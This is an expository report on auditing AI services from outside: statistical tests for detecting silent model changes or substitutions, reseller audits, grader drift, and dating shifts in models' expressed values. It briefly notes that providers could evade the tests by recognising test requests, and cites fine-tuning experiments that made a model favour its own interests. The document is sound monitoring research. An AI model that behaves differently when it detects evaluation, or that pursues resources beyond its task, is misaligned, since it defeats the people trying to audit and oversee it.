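Some developers thought the planning test was normal because large software companies often test changes on their users. Others replied that changing a button is different from changing the work a customer is paying for, and that an undisclosed test could do harm if the customer used the model to screen job applicants. Notifying users first can change how they behave, but letting them opt out need not spoil the experiment. If the company assigns versions at random among the users who stay, the comparison remains sound for them, though it may not hold for those who left.

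## Testing whether the served model has changed

Changelogs, labels under answers and fields in API responses all come from the company that runs the service. Researchers can also check the service from outside by sending it the same prompts repeatedly and comparing the outputs. Some tests check whether an endpoint has changed since an earlier date, and others check whether it matches a trusted copy of the model it is supposed to serve.

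Testing an endpoint for changes over time and comparing it with a trusted copy of the model can give different results. A reseller that has always served a cheaper substitute will show no change, and an endpoint that matches the trusted copy today may have served a different model last month.

Testing whether an endpoint has changed and testing whether it matches a trusted copy involve much the same statistics. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats both as comparisons between a reference distribution of outputs, P, and the endpoint's current distribution, Q. P comes from the same endpoint at an earlier date when the researcher is looking for a change, and from the trusted copy, such as published weights running on the researcher's own machine, when checking for a match. For both tests, the researcher needs to know how much the outputs vary when nothing has changed.

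### Why identical requests get different results

Answers vary because tokens are sampled, but the token probabilities themselves also vary. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025 and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Each token's log probability fluctuated around a steady average.

One reason is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, 100 plus 0.4 is 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding 100 to that gives 101. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of additions. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores at a busy hour and a quiet one. Chauvin and colleagues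 credit this explanation to Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab. Successive requests may also go to different chips, which don't all do the arithmetic in the same way.

Because of this serving noise, two sets of log probabilities will almost never be equal, even if the company has changed nothing. A researcher therefore can't detect a model change just by checking whether they match.

Some real changes are not much larger than the noise. The usual example is quantization (serving a model at lower numerical precision). Developers often publish weights as 16-bit numbers, which a provider can round to 8 or 4 bits. Rounding to 4 bits shrinks a model with eight billion weights from about 16 gigabytes to about 4 and changes nearly every weight slightly.

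### Log probability tracking

The cheapest test for a change works on endpoints that return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues' procedure has five steps:

1. Send the prompt "x" and request one token of output, with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens (usually the top 5 to 20).
2. Repeat the request N times, and collect another N responses at a later date.
3. Average each token's log probability over each set of responses. If a token is missing from a response, use the lowest value in that response, because the missing token's value can't be higher.
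4. For each token, take the absolute difference between the two averages. The mean of these differences is the test statistic, S.
5. Pool all 2N responses, split them at random into two groups of N, and compute S again. Do this many times to see how large S gets by chance.

In symbols, with n tokens and averages a_i (before) and b_i (after):

S = (1/n) × Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

Suppose three tokens had average log probabilities of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 last week and have −0.56, −1.11 and −3.03 today. The absolute differences are 0.06, 0.09 and 0.03, so their average, S, is 0.06. If only 12 of 1,000 random splits give an S that large, the p-value is 0.012, and noise is an unlikely explanation. This comparison with random splits is called a permutation test, and it doesn't assume that the noise follows a particular distribution.

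The method needs few responses because a log probability carries far more information than a sampled token. In this example, the top token's probability fell from 61% to 57%. A researcher who saw only the sampled tokens would need roughly 1,500 responses from each date for that drop to equal two standard errors. With log probabilities, each response gives the probability directly, with a little noise, so ten responses from each date may be enough.

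To measure how well this works, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. They fine-tuned some (trained them further on a few examples) and deleted weights from others or added random noise. They then mixed the test requests with simulated traffic to get realistic serving noise. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that comparing the original with an altered model produces a larger test statistic than comparing the original with itself. The score ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect method.

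| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Yearly cost of hourly monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing, which compares longer answers | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The top two intervals overlap, so the algebra questions may be nearly as accurate overall as log probability tracking, but they cost over 2,000 times as much. Log probability tracking was clearly better at finding small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, whereas the algebra questions needed about one in sixteen to be deleted and Model Equality Testing needed half.

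The $0.14 pays for one request an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. A full test in the benchmark used ten responses from each side, so monitoring at that rate means waiting several hours after a change to collect enough responses.

LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, was hard to detect with any of the methods. In one model, 16 steps of LoRA changed the weights less than a thousandth as much as 16 steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

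### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months in 2025. They identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

To raise these alarms, they compared each endpoint's latest 24 responses with the 24 before, and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They did not use the permutation test, which would produce about 227 false alarms a day if run hourly on 189 endpoints at the usual 5% significance level.

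That threshold is very high. An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, and the shift in the example above had an S of only 0.06. The field study was therefore much less sensitive than the benchmark, and the total number of changes was probably higher than 37.

Hosts of open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 alarms. Anyone can download those weights and check that the file hasn't changed, but hosts can run the same file differently. Two of the other three alarms involved models on Microsoft's Azure, including GPT-4o, and the third involved xAI's Grok 4.

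None of OpenAI's own 19 endpoints triggered an alarm. The average endpoint had 0.86 suspected changes a year, and at that rate the 6.9 years of combined monitoring at OpenAI would have produced about six, so chance is a poor explanation for finding none. The result is good evidence that those endpoints had few large, abrupt changes in how they answered "x", but weaker evidence about small changes or about a rollout spread over several days, which might never have produced a big enough jump from one day to the next.

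The study's main weakness is that the researchers had no independent record of when the endpoints changed. They asked several providers about earlier alarms. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one alarm probably had a trivial cause. On an endpoint hosted by Chutes, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens.

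Many endpoints don't allow this test. Of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% returned log probabilities. Access can also become more restricted during a study. On September 24, 2025, GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter began requiring at least 16 tokens of output, although OpenAI's own API still accepted requests for a single token.

### Border Input tracking

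*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the output text. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's top choice.

Near-ties are useful because of how temperature works. If two tokens lead the rest and the gap between their scores is d, the leading one has probability

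1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

When there is no gap between the logits of the top two tokens, each comes up half the time. If an update to the model creates a gap of 0.05, the leading token's probability rises to only 51% at a temperature of 1, and detecting that would take about 13,000 samples from each date. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 99.3%, and a handful of samples will usually show the change. On an ordinary prompt, where the gap was already 2 before the update, low-temperature samples don't show the change because the leading token comes up practically every time both before and after.

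For two tokens, the researchers' general formula for the strength of the signal in each sample reduces to

SNR² = p × (1 − p) × (δ / T)²

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, p is the probability of one of the tokens and δ is the change in the gap. At a tie, p × (1 − p) is one quarter, so the ratio grows without limit as the temperature falls toward zero. Away from a tie, p × (1 − p) shrinks faster than 1/T² grows, and the ratio falls to zero.

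The researchers found many exact ties, which should almost never occur between real numbers. They attribute the ties to limited precision, which rounds close scores to the same value, and to serving noise, which can change which of two close scores is higher. The noise that makes log probabilities harder to compare therefore helps here.

To find border inputs, the researchers sent each candidate prompt three times at temperature zero and kept those whose first output token varied. With up to 2,000 one-token prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They could not search two endpoints because the models reasoned before answering and the API hid the reasoning, including the first token.

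### Why one prompt is not enough

In its simplest form, the method compares supports, the sets of tokens the model can output for a given input. The researcher samples the model's output on a border input many times to build a reference set, samples again later, and concludes that the model has changed if any token appears in only one set. If the reference set contains "A" and "B" and the new one contains only "A", the tie between the two tokens seems to have broken.

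But a small sample can miss a token by chance. If "A" and "B" are equally likely, the chance that three draws all come out the same is

2 × (1/2)³ = 25%

With one prompt and three new draws, the test would give a false alarm on an unchanged endpoint a quarter of the time. If it used five prompts and treated any missing token as a change, the false alarm rate would rise to 76%, the chance of at least one miss (1 − 0.75⁵).

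Chauvin and colleagues therefore average the total variation distance across prompts. For each prompt, this distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each token. If the reference split is 50–50, three new draws that split two to one give a distance of 1/6, and three identical draws give 1/2. For an unchanged endpoint, the average over five prompts reaches 1/2 only if every prompt gives three identical draws, which happens about 0.1% of the time. If every tie has broken, each prompt always gives identical draws, so the average is always 1/2.

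On an extended version of the earlier benchmark, sampling five prompts three times each gave an AUC of 0.9, and hourly monitoring cost $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method reached 0.61 at a similar cost.

The researchers also ran the test once a day for 23 days on 53 commercial endpoints, with 50 reference draws per prompt. To filter out temporary faults, they counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Eight endpoints met that condition. One change matches an entry in Together AI's public changelog, the redirect of a Mistral model to a newer one on January 29, 2026. Two others involved the same DeepSeek model at different hosts. The researchers suspect that these hosts made a swap like one Together AI had announced, but they could not confirm it.

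The match shows that the method can detect a real change without prior knowledge of it. This was an easy case, though, because Together AI had replaced the whole model. There is again no ground truth for the other seven.

Eight changes in 23 days works out to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log probability study. The two studies monitored different endpoints and used different alarm rules, so the higher rate doesn't mean providers had become less stable.

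### Comparing an endpoint with a trusted copy

Model Equality Testing can compare an endpoint with its own past or with a trusted copy. In Gao and colleagues' main experiments, the researcher sends 25 prompts to both sources, collects an average of ten answers per prompt from each, and lines the answers up to count how often two of them have the same token (or character) in the same position. The distance between the sources is

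D = (average match within the reference) + (average match within the endpoint) − 2 × (average match between them)

Suppose two reference answers to the same prompt match in 12 positions on average, two endpoint answers also match in 12, but a reference answer and an endpoint answer match in only 9. Then D = 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sources run the same model, D should be close to zero, and a permutation test shows how far from zero it can get by chance.

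In simulations with full-precision weights as the reference, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern the provider adds to the text). Power is the chance of detecting a real difference. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It could detect fine-tuning on computer code even though the test prompts came from Wikipedia, which suggests that training on one subject affects answers on others.

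Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights. One endpoint at Perplexity was about as far from those weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Every Together AI endpoint passed, and the paper discloses that one of its three authors co-founded that company. These results are more than two years old, so they are weak evidence of what the same hosts serve now.

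The rank-based uniformity test of Zhu and colleagues needs fewer requests to the endpoint but more answers from the reference model. For each of 100 prompts, the researcher gets one answer from the endpoint and 100 from a local copy of the model. The researcher then uses the local copy to rank the possible tokens at each position from most to least likely, and scores each of the 101 answers by the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. Finally, the researcher notes where the endpoint answer's score falls among the 100 local scores.

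If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in that order. Over 100 prompts, about ten answers should fall in each tenth of the order. If 30 fall in the top tenth, the models or their settings probably differ. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard test of uniformity, computes a p-value from all 100 positions.

This test detected most of the 4-bit models more reliably than Model Equality Testing did. It could barely detect 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, which it flagged about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it would flag an unchanged model. The competing methods did little better. An outsider who tests only the model's text output is therefore unlikely to notice careful 8-bit quantization. Such quantization may also make little difference to the model's values, but these experiments didn't measure that.

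Zhu and colleagues' tests of live endpoints show that a small formatting difference can trigger a flag. Model Equality Testing flagged Mistral on Hugging Face's service every time, while the rank-based test rarely did. The cause was a missing space at the start of each answer. When the researchers put the space back, Model Equality Testing's flag rate fell from 100% to 21%.

Both methods need a reference of known origin, because nothing in an endpoint's answer proves which model wrote it. The rank-based test also needs the reference model's internal scores, which limits it to models with downloadable weights. Model Equality Testing needs only text, so a researcher can use answers saved from a closed model, such as GPT-6, to test the same API later or to test a reseller. But these comparisons can't show that OpenAI's own API serves the model OpenAI says it does, because OpenAI is the only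 source of a trusted copy.

### Disagreement about log probabilities

Cai and colleagues are much more pessimistic, concluding that software-only methods are "fundamentally unreliable" for catching substitution. They argue that tests on text need many queries and miss subtle substitutions, and that noise from the serving system keeps comparisons of log probabilities from working. They recommend hardware that can prove which model is running.

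Differences in what each test compares explain much of the apparent conflict between this and the work of Chauvin and colleagues, who got their best results from log probabilities under serving noise. Someone who checks a provider's log probabilities against a local copy is comparing outputs from different chips and software, so a lasting difference may have nothing to do with the weights. Someone who tracks one endpoint over time is comparing outputs from roughly the same chips and software, and can average the noise away. If the provider changes either, the test raises an alarm, which is correct when the goal is to detect any change in the service.

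Log probabilities are better suited to detecting a change in the served model than to proving which model it is. Even if monitoring detects no change for a long time, the endpoint may have been serving the wrong model from the start.

### Audits of resellers

Substitution is a practical problem among unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (*Real Money, Fake Models*, 2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, which sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where the answers come from. Researchers often use them because the official APIs are expensive or unavailable in their country. They found 17 such services in 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review.

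The auditors tested eight models at each of three services, for a total of 24 endpoints. They used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised. Two services' "GPT-5" looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and one service's "GPT-4o mini" looked like Qwen2.5-7B. Three more endpoints matched the right model but at an unusually large distance.

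To find out how often the tools make mistakes, the auditors built six endpoints of their own, three honest and three with a substituted model:

| Method | Honest endpoints wrongly flagged | Substitutions missed |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 3.00% | 5.00% |
| Model Equality Testing | 4.67% | 18.67% |

At a 3% error rate, 24 endpoints that all served the advertised model would produce fewer than one false match on average, so such errors can't account for eleven. But some of the eleven don't look like fraud. One service's "GPT-5 mini" matched the full GPT-5, and two services' "Gemini 2.0 Flash" matched the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. A reseller would rarely save money by sending a more capable model, so these may be careless upgrades, or the test may have confused closely related models, a kind of error that the six test endpoints only partly covered.

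All three services passed the fingerprint test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through the resellers and 84% through Google. In a test with disguised harmful requests, its harmfulness score (higher means more harmful answers) was about 0.67 through the resellers and 0.90 through Google. A safety researcher who used a reseller would have reported that Gemini was considerably safer than it was.

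The audit doesn't establish the cause, which could be a different reasoning setting, a hidden system prompt or a substitute that the fingerprint failed to catch. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a match as evidence, but not proof, of an endpoint's identity. They also don't extend their findings to the other 14 services.

A newer test needs only 250 queries, so researchers can run it before every study. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) proposes asking a model to make five simple choices, such as picking a letter, a number or a color from a list. A model's answers to such questions follow a stable and distinctive pattern. The researcher asks each question 50 times and uses a chi-squared test to compare the answer counts with those from 1,000 stored answers to the same question from a trusted endpoint. A formula that gives extra weight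 to very small p-values then combines the five results, so a clear difference on one question can be enough to detect a change.

The 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models in the cost analysis. For those models, which included GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. Across all 16 models in the study, it clearly separated endpoints serving the claimed model from those serving a substitute, including most substitutes from the same model family.

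The stored answers can also help identify a substitute and estimate how often a service uses it, which is r in the formula for the chain. In simulations where half the requests went to the substitute, the estimate was typically off by about six percentage points. The simulations assumed that every request had the same chance of going to the substitute, which is rarely true of a real router.

All these tests can fail if a provider recognizes the test requests and handles them differently from ordinary ones.

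### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm shows that outputs to the test prompts have changed or differ from the reference, but it doesn't show why. A new mix of models, new weights and new conditions (r, p and c in the formula for the chain) can each cause an alarm.

Miao and colleagues changed the settings while keeping the model the same, so any alarm their test raised about a substituted model was false. When they added a persona or a long but neutral text to GPT-6 Sol's instructions, the test raised an alarm every time. Instructing DeepSeek's Flash model to answer in lowercase or in a particular format triggered an alarm at least 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was steadier, with alarms in at most 31% of tests after minor changes such as a neutral system prompt.

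An alarm also doesn't show that the model's values have changed. The most sensitive tests can detect a single step of fine-tuning from the model's reply to the prompt "x", and such a step might leave the rate at which the model endorses bad plans unchanged at 23%. A larger statistical distance between outputs doesn't reliably mean a larger change in behavior. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on a coding test, this distance explained only about 39% of the variation in the differences between their scores.

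The absence of an alarm is just as limited as evidence. A harmless prompt such as "x" is unlikely to reach the models that answer flagged messages, so a change to those models would go unnoticed. Adding sensitive prompts to the monitoring can reduce this gap, but it costs more. Even then, the test would show only that the answers had changed, not whether the model had become more cautious, more flattering or just more likely to begin with a different word.

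## Measuring and dating a change in expressed values

To find out whether a service's expressed values have changed, a researcher needs to repeat the same test of values over weeks or months. The hard part is keeping everything except the service constant, including the scoring.

### Building a repeated value test

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, offers a good template. Each of the two main tests covers one tendency, such as whether a model turns down resources and access that its task doesn't require. Each test has 30 questions, all worded six ways, and a written rule for which replies count as aligned. The extra wordings keep the result from depending on one phrasing. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* used eleven wordings of each statement for the same reason.

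The questions must also be of the same kind on each date. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that models sided with the left on a questionnaire about principles but with the center-right on actual referendum proposals. A researcher who switched from the questionnaire to the proposals between dates would report a swing to the right in a model that hadn't changed. It also helps if the model doesn't start near the top of the scale. One of Kaplan's models gave the aligned answer 96% of the time, which left almost no room to measure improvement.

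Reasoning may be the most important setting to hold fixed. Kaplan fine-tuned a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice that was three-quarters subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy fine-tuned only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the model trained on harmful advice gave aligned answers to the self-interest questions about 1 point less often, which is within the noise. With reasoning off, the gap was 30 points. A company could therefore change a model's expressed values by shortening its reasoning, without changing the weights, and a researcher who tests in only one mode could miss a large change in the weights.

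Each test needs a fresh conversation, and the order of the questions can also matter. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 presidential actions and 15 possible reforms twice a day for 30 days, using a new temporary chat each time. Both runs on a given day used the same question order, but the order changed from day to day. On a scale from −5 to +5, scores for the actions differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more between consecutive days than within the same day. Vasilyev thinks the change in order is the most likely reason, since one day of news can hardly change how a chatbot scores an old policy. Researchers can avoid this noise by reusing one order or by putting each question in its own conversation.

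In a null test, the researcher runs the same questions twice on the same model. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference shows how much noise remains. In Kaplan's 40 null tests on self-interest, the two runs typically differed by about 3 points.

It is better to report each value separately than to combine them into one score. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the rate of aligned answers across seven areas fell by 2.6 points after harmful training, which could have been chance, but the rate for self-interest fell by about 18 points. Similarly, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that one component of a commercial model's bias halved between June and August while another stayed exactly the same, although the model's name had not changed.

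Finally, the researcher should keep the full text of every answer, because a score can't be regraded.

### A new grader can create a false change

Another language model usually grades the answers, since few people can read thousands of them a week. If the grader changes, the results can shift even if the tested model stays the same.

Suppose a model endorses 23% of bad plans in both March and June (the numbers are invented). The March grader flags 90% of the endorsements and wrongly flags 5% of the other answers, so the measured endorsement rate is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 5% = 24.6%. The updated grader used in June flags 95% of the endorsements and wrongly flags 14% of the other answers, so the measured rate is 0.23 × 95% + 0.77 × 14% = 32.6%. The measured rate rises by eight points even though the actual rate is unchanged.

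In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight graders score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma was stricter on a set of specially chosen proposals, but on the wider pool the difference could have been chance. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave the same score to 93% of the proposals, although it wrote a specific rationale for each one. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that severity shifted in all five essay-grader updates it examined, with no consistent direction even within one company. Neither study tested graders on answers about values, but I see no reason to expect value graders to be steadier.

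Pinning the grader to one snapshot keeps it fixed only until the provider retires that snapshot. Kirgis and colleagues used two human graders and the first GPT-5 snapshot, which shuts down on December 11, 2026. Anyone continuing that series should grade a set of stored answers with both the snapshot and its replacement before then. An open-weight grader, such as the Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct model Kaplan used, avoids the deadline because researchers can download and keep it.

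A fixed set of human-labeled answers can reveal a shift in grading when the grader has to change or might change unannounced. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) calls these answers anchors and has the current grader rescore them at regular intervals. Their text never changes, so a shift in their scores can only come from the grader. In Li's main experiment, the method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash as grader in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the system under test. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 grading calls are enough to check a new grader before use. The anchors should resemble the real test material because a grader can work on one kind of text and fail on another, as the Mistral grader did when it told code reviews apart but failed on proposals.

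An imperfect grader understates real changes, even if the same grader scores both periods. Kaplan argues that using the same grader cancels its biases, which is true when the model hasn't changed. But Kaplan's classifier for medical advice flagged 77% of known harmful answers and none of the correct ones, so a true rise of 10 percentage points in harmful answers would appear as 7.7.

### The 2023 ChatGPT study

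*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) started the best-known dispute over how to read a before-and-after comparison. The study put the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through OpenAI's API, with the default system prompt and a temperature of 0.1. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. GPT-4 also answered 97.6% of 1,506 opinion-poll questions in March but only 22.1% in June.

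Many readers took the paper as proof that GPT-4 had gotten worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that it showed a change in behavior, not a loss of capability. In the version they criticized, every number in the math test was prime. They added 500 composite numbers and found that the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite". On a test with only primes, this change in guessing looked like a collapse in ability. The coding test was also misleading because it failed any answer that contained more than runnable code, and the June model had started putting formatting marks around its code.

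The revised paper, the source of the figures above, supports much of this criticism. It uses equal numbers of primes and composites, so 51.1% is about what a model would score by always answering "composite". When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text from the code, GPT-4's success rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

But Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that all four models were "equally awful" at the math, which doesn't fit the March model's 84.0% accuracy on the balanced set. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with small factors, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites in their range, more than half of which are even and therefore easy to recognize as composite.

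A value test measures behavior itself, so the distinction between capability and behavior matters less, but a researcher can still mistake one change in behavior for another. If "agree" is always the left-wing answer on a questionnaire, a model that starts agreeing with everything will seem to have moved left. Testing whether a model can identify prime numbers by showing it only primes has the same flaw. Reversing half of the questionnaire's statements fixes the problem.

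Refusals to answer can be just as misleading. In June, GPT-4 declined some of the poll questions, saying that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions. Suppose a model gives the left-wing answer to 40% of economic questions and 60% of social ones, and a survey has equal numbers of each. If the model answers every question, 50% of its answers are left-wing. If it later stops answering the economic questions, that figure rises to 60%, even though its opinions haven't changed. This is another composition effect, but here the mix of questions changes instead of the mix of models. Researchers therefore need to record declining, hedging and unreadable answers in separate categories. As with fallbacks, they should compare only the questions that the model answered both times.

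Chen and colleagues got a cleaner result from GPT-3.5, which answered almost every poll question in both March and June. Between the two months, 27% of its answers changed. When they ran the same version twice, only 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so chance explains only a small part of the change.

### How many answers a test needs

Suppose a researcher wants to detect a rise in refusals from 20% to 26%. With p₁ and p₂ as the two rates, the number of independent answers needed in each period is approximately

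n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. For these rates, n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1924) / 0.0036, or about 770 answers per period. At 100 answers a day, that takes about eight days on each side of the change. Detecting a rise half as large, from 20% to 23%, takes about 2,900 answers per period.

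The formula assumes independent answers, and repeated answers to one prompt are not independent evidence about refusals in general. If the model refuses a certain prompt nearly every time, the tenth refusal adds almost nothing to the first. For m answers per prompt, the required number grows by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ measures how similar answers to the same prompt are, from 0 for no more alike than answers to different prompts to 1 for identical. With ten answers per prompt and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the researcher needs about 2,160 answers instead of 770. Different wordings of one question are related in the same way. Kaplan measured design effects between 0.9 and 3.0 on the self-interest test. At 3.0, the eight days become 23.

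Using the same prompts in both periods lets the researcher compare each prompt with itself, which cancels out differences in the prompts' sensitivity. But a change may affect only some prompts, and only a larger number of different prompts can show how widespread it is.

Small test sets can miss sizable changes in expressed values. Kaplan's 30 questions could reliably detect a shift of about 3 points in a model that nearly always gave the aligned answer, but in models whose answers varied more, the shift had to be at least 6.5 to 11 points or so. For a set of 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable shift was 11 to 23 points, so the set would probably miss a rise in refusals from 20% to 26%. A report of "no change" should therefore include the largest change that the test could have missed.

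### Political questionnaires across versions

Researchers have retested models' political views more often than any other expressed values. In "Turning right?" (2025), Liu, Panwang and Gu gave versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic and a social axis. They collected 3,000 responses from each model, using three accounts and default settings, according to Hedrih's *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically* (2025). Every model scored in the libertarian-left quadrant, but newer versions were further to the right. The test has only 62 statements, so the 3,000 responses carry much less information than 3,000 independent ones would.

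*ChatGPT may be shifting ‘rightward’ in political bias, study finds* (Desmarais, 2025) lists the researchers' three possible explanations for the shift: different training data, interactions with users, and updates to the chatbot. Comparing versions can't show which of these caused the shift. It also can't show when the shift reached people using ChatGPT, because that depends on when each user received each version.

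Comparing only two versions can also hide changes between them. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scored how consistently models handle politically opposed requests. GPT-4 scored 41%, GPT-5 65%, GPT-5.2 43% and GPT-5.5 57%. A study of only GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 would have found a two-point rise and missed GPT-5's higher score.

Sometimes a researcher can't repeat the earlier test. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 4.3's answers from July 2026 with archived Grok 3 answers from February to the same conversations. Grok 3 had taken a position in at most 8% of its answers to the opening question and the first follow-up that pressed it. Grok 3 is no longer available, so nobody can check that baseline by asking it more questions.

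Regular measurement helps date a change more precisely. *Changing Tunes* put 200 political questions to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. It found a small drift to the right and more hedging over time. The shifts often coincided with new releases, which suggests that the releases caused them, but weekly tests can't distinguish the effect of a release from that of another change in the same week.

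| Study | Schedule | How closely it could date a change |
|---|---|---|
| "Turning right?" | One comparison of versions | Not at all |
| *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* | February and July 2026 | Within about five months |
| *Changing Tunes* | Weekly for 36 weeks | Within about a week |
| Vasilyev | Daily for 30 days | Within about a day |

### Estimating the date

The clearest change in Vasilyev's data came on September 27, 2026, when Mistral's chatbot began writing comments about three times as long and its average confidence in its scores of presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a scale from 1 to 5. Its confidence was lower on every day after the change than on any day before it, so the change can be placed between the sessions of September 26 and 27 without statistics.

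Smaller changes call for change-point estimation, which tries every possible date. For each date, the researcher calculates the average rate before and after it, then adds up the squared differences between each day's rate and the average for its period. The date with the smallest total fits best.

Dates near the best-fitting one often fit the data almost as well. Suppose refusals jump overnight from 20% to 26%, and a researcher collects 100 independent answers a day. A single day's rate has a standard error of about four points, so a day with 23% refusals could belong to either period. Even with long records on both sides of the change, the best-fitting date would be exactly right only about 45% of the time. To be 95% sure of including the true date, the researcher would have to allow about five days in each direction. If the best-fitting date were September 27, the researcher would report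 "between September 22 and October 2". With 1,000 answers a day, the best-fitting date would be right about 98% of the time.

Change-point estimation always produces a date, even if nothing has changed. One check is a permutation test that shuffles the days and finds the best split each time. Retesting every day without a correction is especially risky. Li simulated the common practice of rerunning a standard test at the 5% level whenever a new result arrives. This raised a false alarm in 75% of the records where nothing had changed.

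A single split also doesn't fit a change that comes and goes. Vasilyev asked Claude Sonnet 5 each day for its knowledge cutoff. It usually said January 2026, but it said August from September 18 to 21 and again on September 23 and 24. On those six days it also rated the proposed reforms as less contested. Both its stated cutoff and its ratings returned to normal on September 22.

Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral scores on five of the seven days from September 15 to 21. The share of presidential actions it scored as having no effect rose to 8% at one effort setting and 14% at another, from no more than 2.5% at other times. Vasilyev had picked those days after seeing the data, which makes a difference look more significant than it is. The significance test therefore used a date set by an outside event, the release of Opus 5.5 on September 22, and most of the differences were still significant.

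Averaging over a long period can hide such episodes. If refusals rise by six points on five days of an eight-day period, the eight-day average rises by only 3.75 points. Plotting the daily results before fitting anything is the best protection against this.

In a staged rollout, accounts change on different dates. Mistral began moving accounts to its new system on September 14, but Vasilyev's account didn't move until September 27. The change can therefore be dated to within a day for that account, but the rollout to all of Mistral's users took at least 13 days. A method that looks for a single jump in data pooled from many accounts would pick a date somewhere in the middle of the rollout. Reporting when the first and last accounts changed is more accurate.

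A low-cost change alarm can narrow the interval in which a shift could have happened. With hourly requests, Chauvin and colleagues dated the introduction of a new minimum output length for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter to within an hour. If a weekly value test shows a shift and an hourly alarm went off once during that week, the time of the alarm is the best candidate for the date of the shift, though the service may have changed twice that week.

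### Why complaints and headlines give the wrong date

Complaints are dated by when people posted them, which may not be when the model changed. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, many enthusiasts had been convinced for a couple of months before the ChatGPT study that GPT-4 was getting worse. Skeptics' favorite explanation was that people notice more of a model's limitations as they use it more. Narayanan and Kapoor also suggested that updates had broken prompts that used to work. If the skeptics were right, the complaints would not reflect a change in the model. If updates had broken prompts, each user would notice only when one of their own prompts stopped working.

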